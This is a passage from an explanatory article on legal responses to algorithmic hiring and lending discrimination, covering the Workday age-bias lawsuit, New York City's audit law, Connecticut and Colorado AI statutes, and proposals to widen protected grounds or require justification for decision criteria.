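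Workday also says that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and nearly 500 that had not. This suggests that rejection alone doesn't show the AI was responsible. But finding out whether the features made any difference would require comparing how often similar applicants of different ages were rejected with and without them. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

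### State and city laws

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have them independently audited for bias every year and to publish a summary. The audit compares results by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, so it could catch a model that accepted only Black men and white women. It doesn't have to cover age or disability, and the law doesn't limit how much results can differ between groups. Penalties can reach $1,500 a day for each violation, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

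Connecticut's SB 5 took effect on 1 October 2026. Mills reports that it stops employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims. This rule only helps people who already have a claim.

Colorado's more ambitious 2024 AI Act was designed to make developers and users of high-risk AI take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", but legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026 amid pressure to rewrite it. The act as passed listed more protected grounds than Title VII, including genetic information, reproductive health and limited proficiency in English. But it defined algorithmic discrimination only by those grounds and others that state or federal law already protected, so it would not have covered people refused a loan because they typed in lower case at night.

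### Opening the lists

Legislators can add protected grounds one at a time. Michigan forbids employers to discriminate by weight, which would have given someone in Kaltoft's position a direct claim. Wachter cites a suggestion by Janneke Gerards and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius that socio-economic background could become a suspect category. This might help groups that seem arbitrary but are partly linked to income, such as Android users, though not a group that has no such link and disappears when the lender retrains its model.

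An open list of protected grounds could cover such groups, but courts would need a way to decide which ones qualify. Canada's constitution lets judges recognise grounds similar to the listed ones. The Supreme Court of Canada looks for traits that people can't change, or can change only with unacceptable harm to their identity. Typing in lower case would not meet this test unless courts accepted Wachter's idea of artificial immutability.

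### Justifying any important criterion

Another approach is to require a justification for every criterion used in important decisions, whoever it affects. The difficulty is deciding how good the justification must be. Dropping the question about capital letters would give loans to another 140 reliable payers and cost the lender $50,000, about 2% of its profit on the 10,000 loans.

If a criterion only has to be helpful to the business, the question about capitals passes easily. If the benefit has to outweigh the harm, the lender might have to drop that question, while income would probably pass because ignoring it would cost the lender much more. A strict standard would protect unlisted groups, but lenders would have to test many features this way and courts would have to second-guess many ordinary business decisions. Limiting the duty to areas such as credit, work and housing would make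 it more manageable.

The right to reasonable inferences that Wachter and Mittelstadt propose is a version of this approach. The organisation would have to explain its inferences in advance, so the protection wouldn't depend on refused applicants finding each other. This is an advantage over a right to sue, which is of little use to people who don't know why they were refused. But a regulator would have to check the explanations, and a lender could satisfy a weak regulator by showing that its model predicts well.

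A general duty also shouldn't replace the stronger rules on race, sex and other listed grounds. If courts applied the same test to every criterion, they might accept a small gain in accuracy as a reason to exclude people by race, just as they accept it for excluding people by their use of capital letters. Legislators could avoid this by keeping the existing lists and adding a lighter duty for everything else, much as the European Court of Human Rights examines some kinds of unequal treatment more strictly than others.
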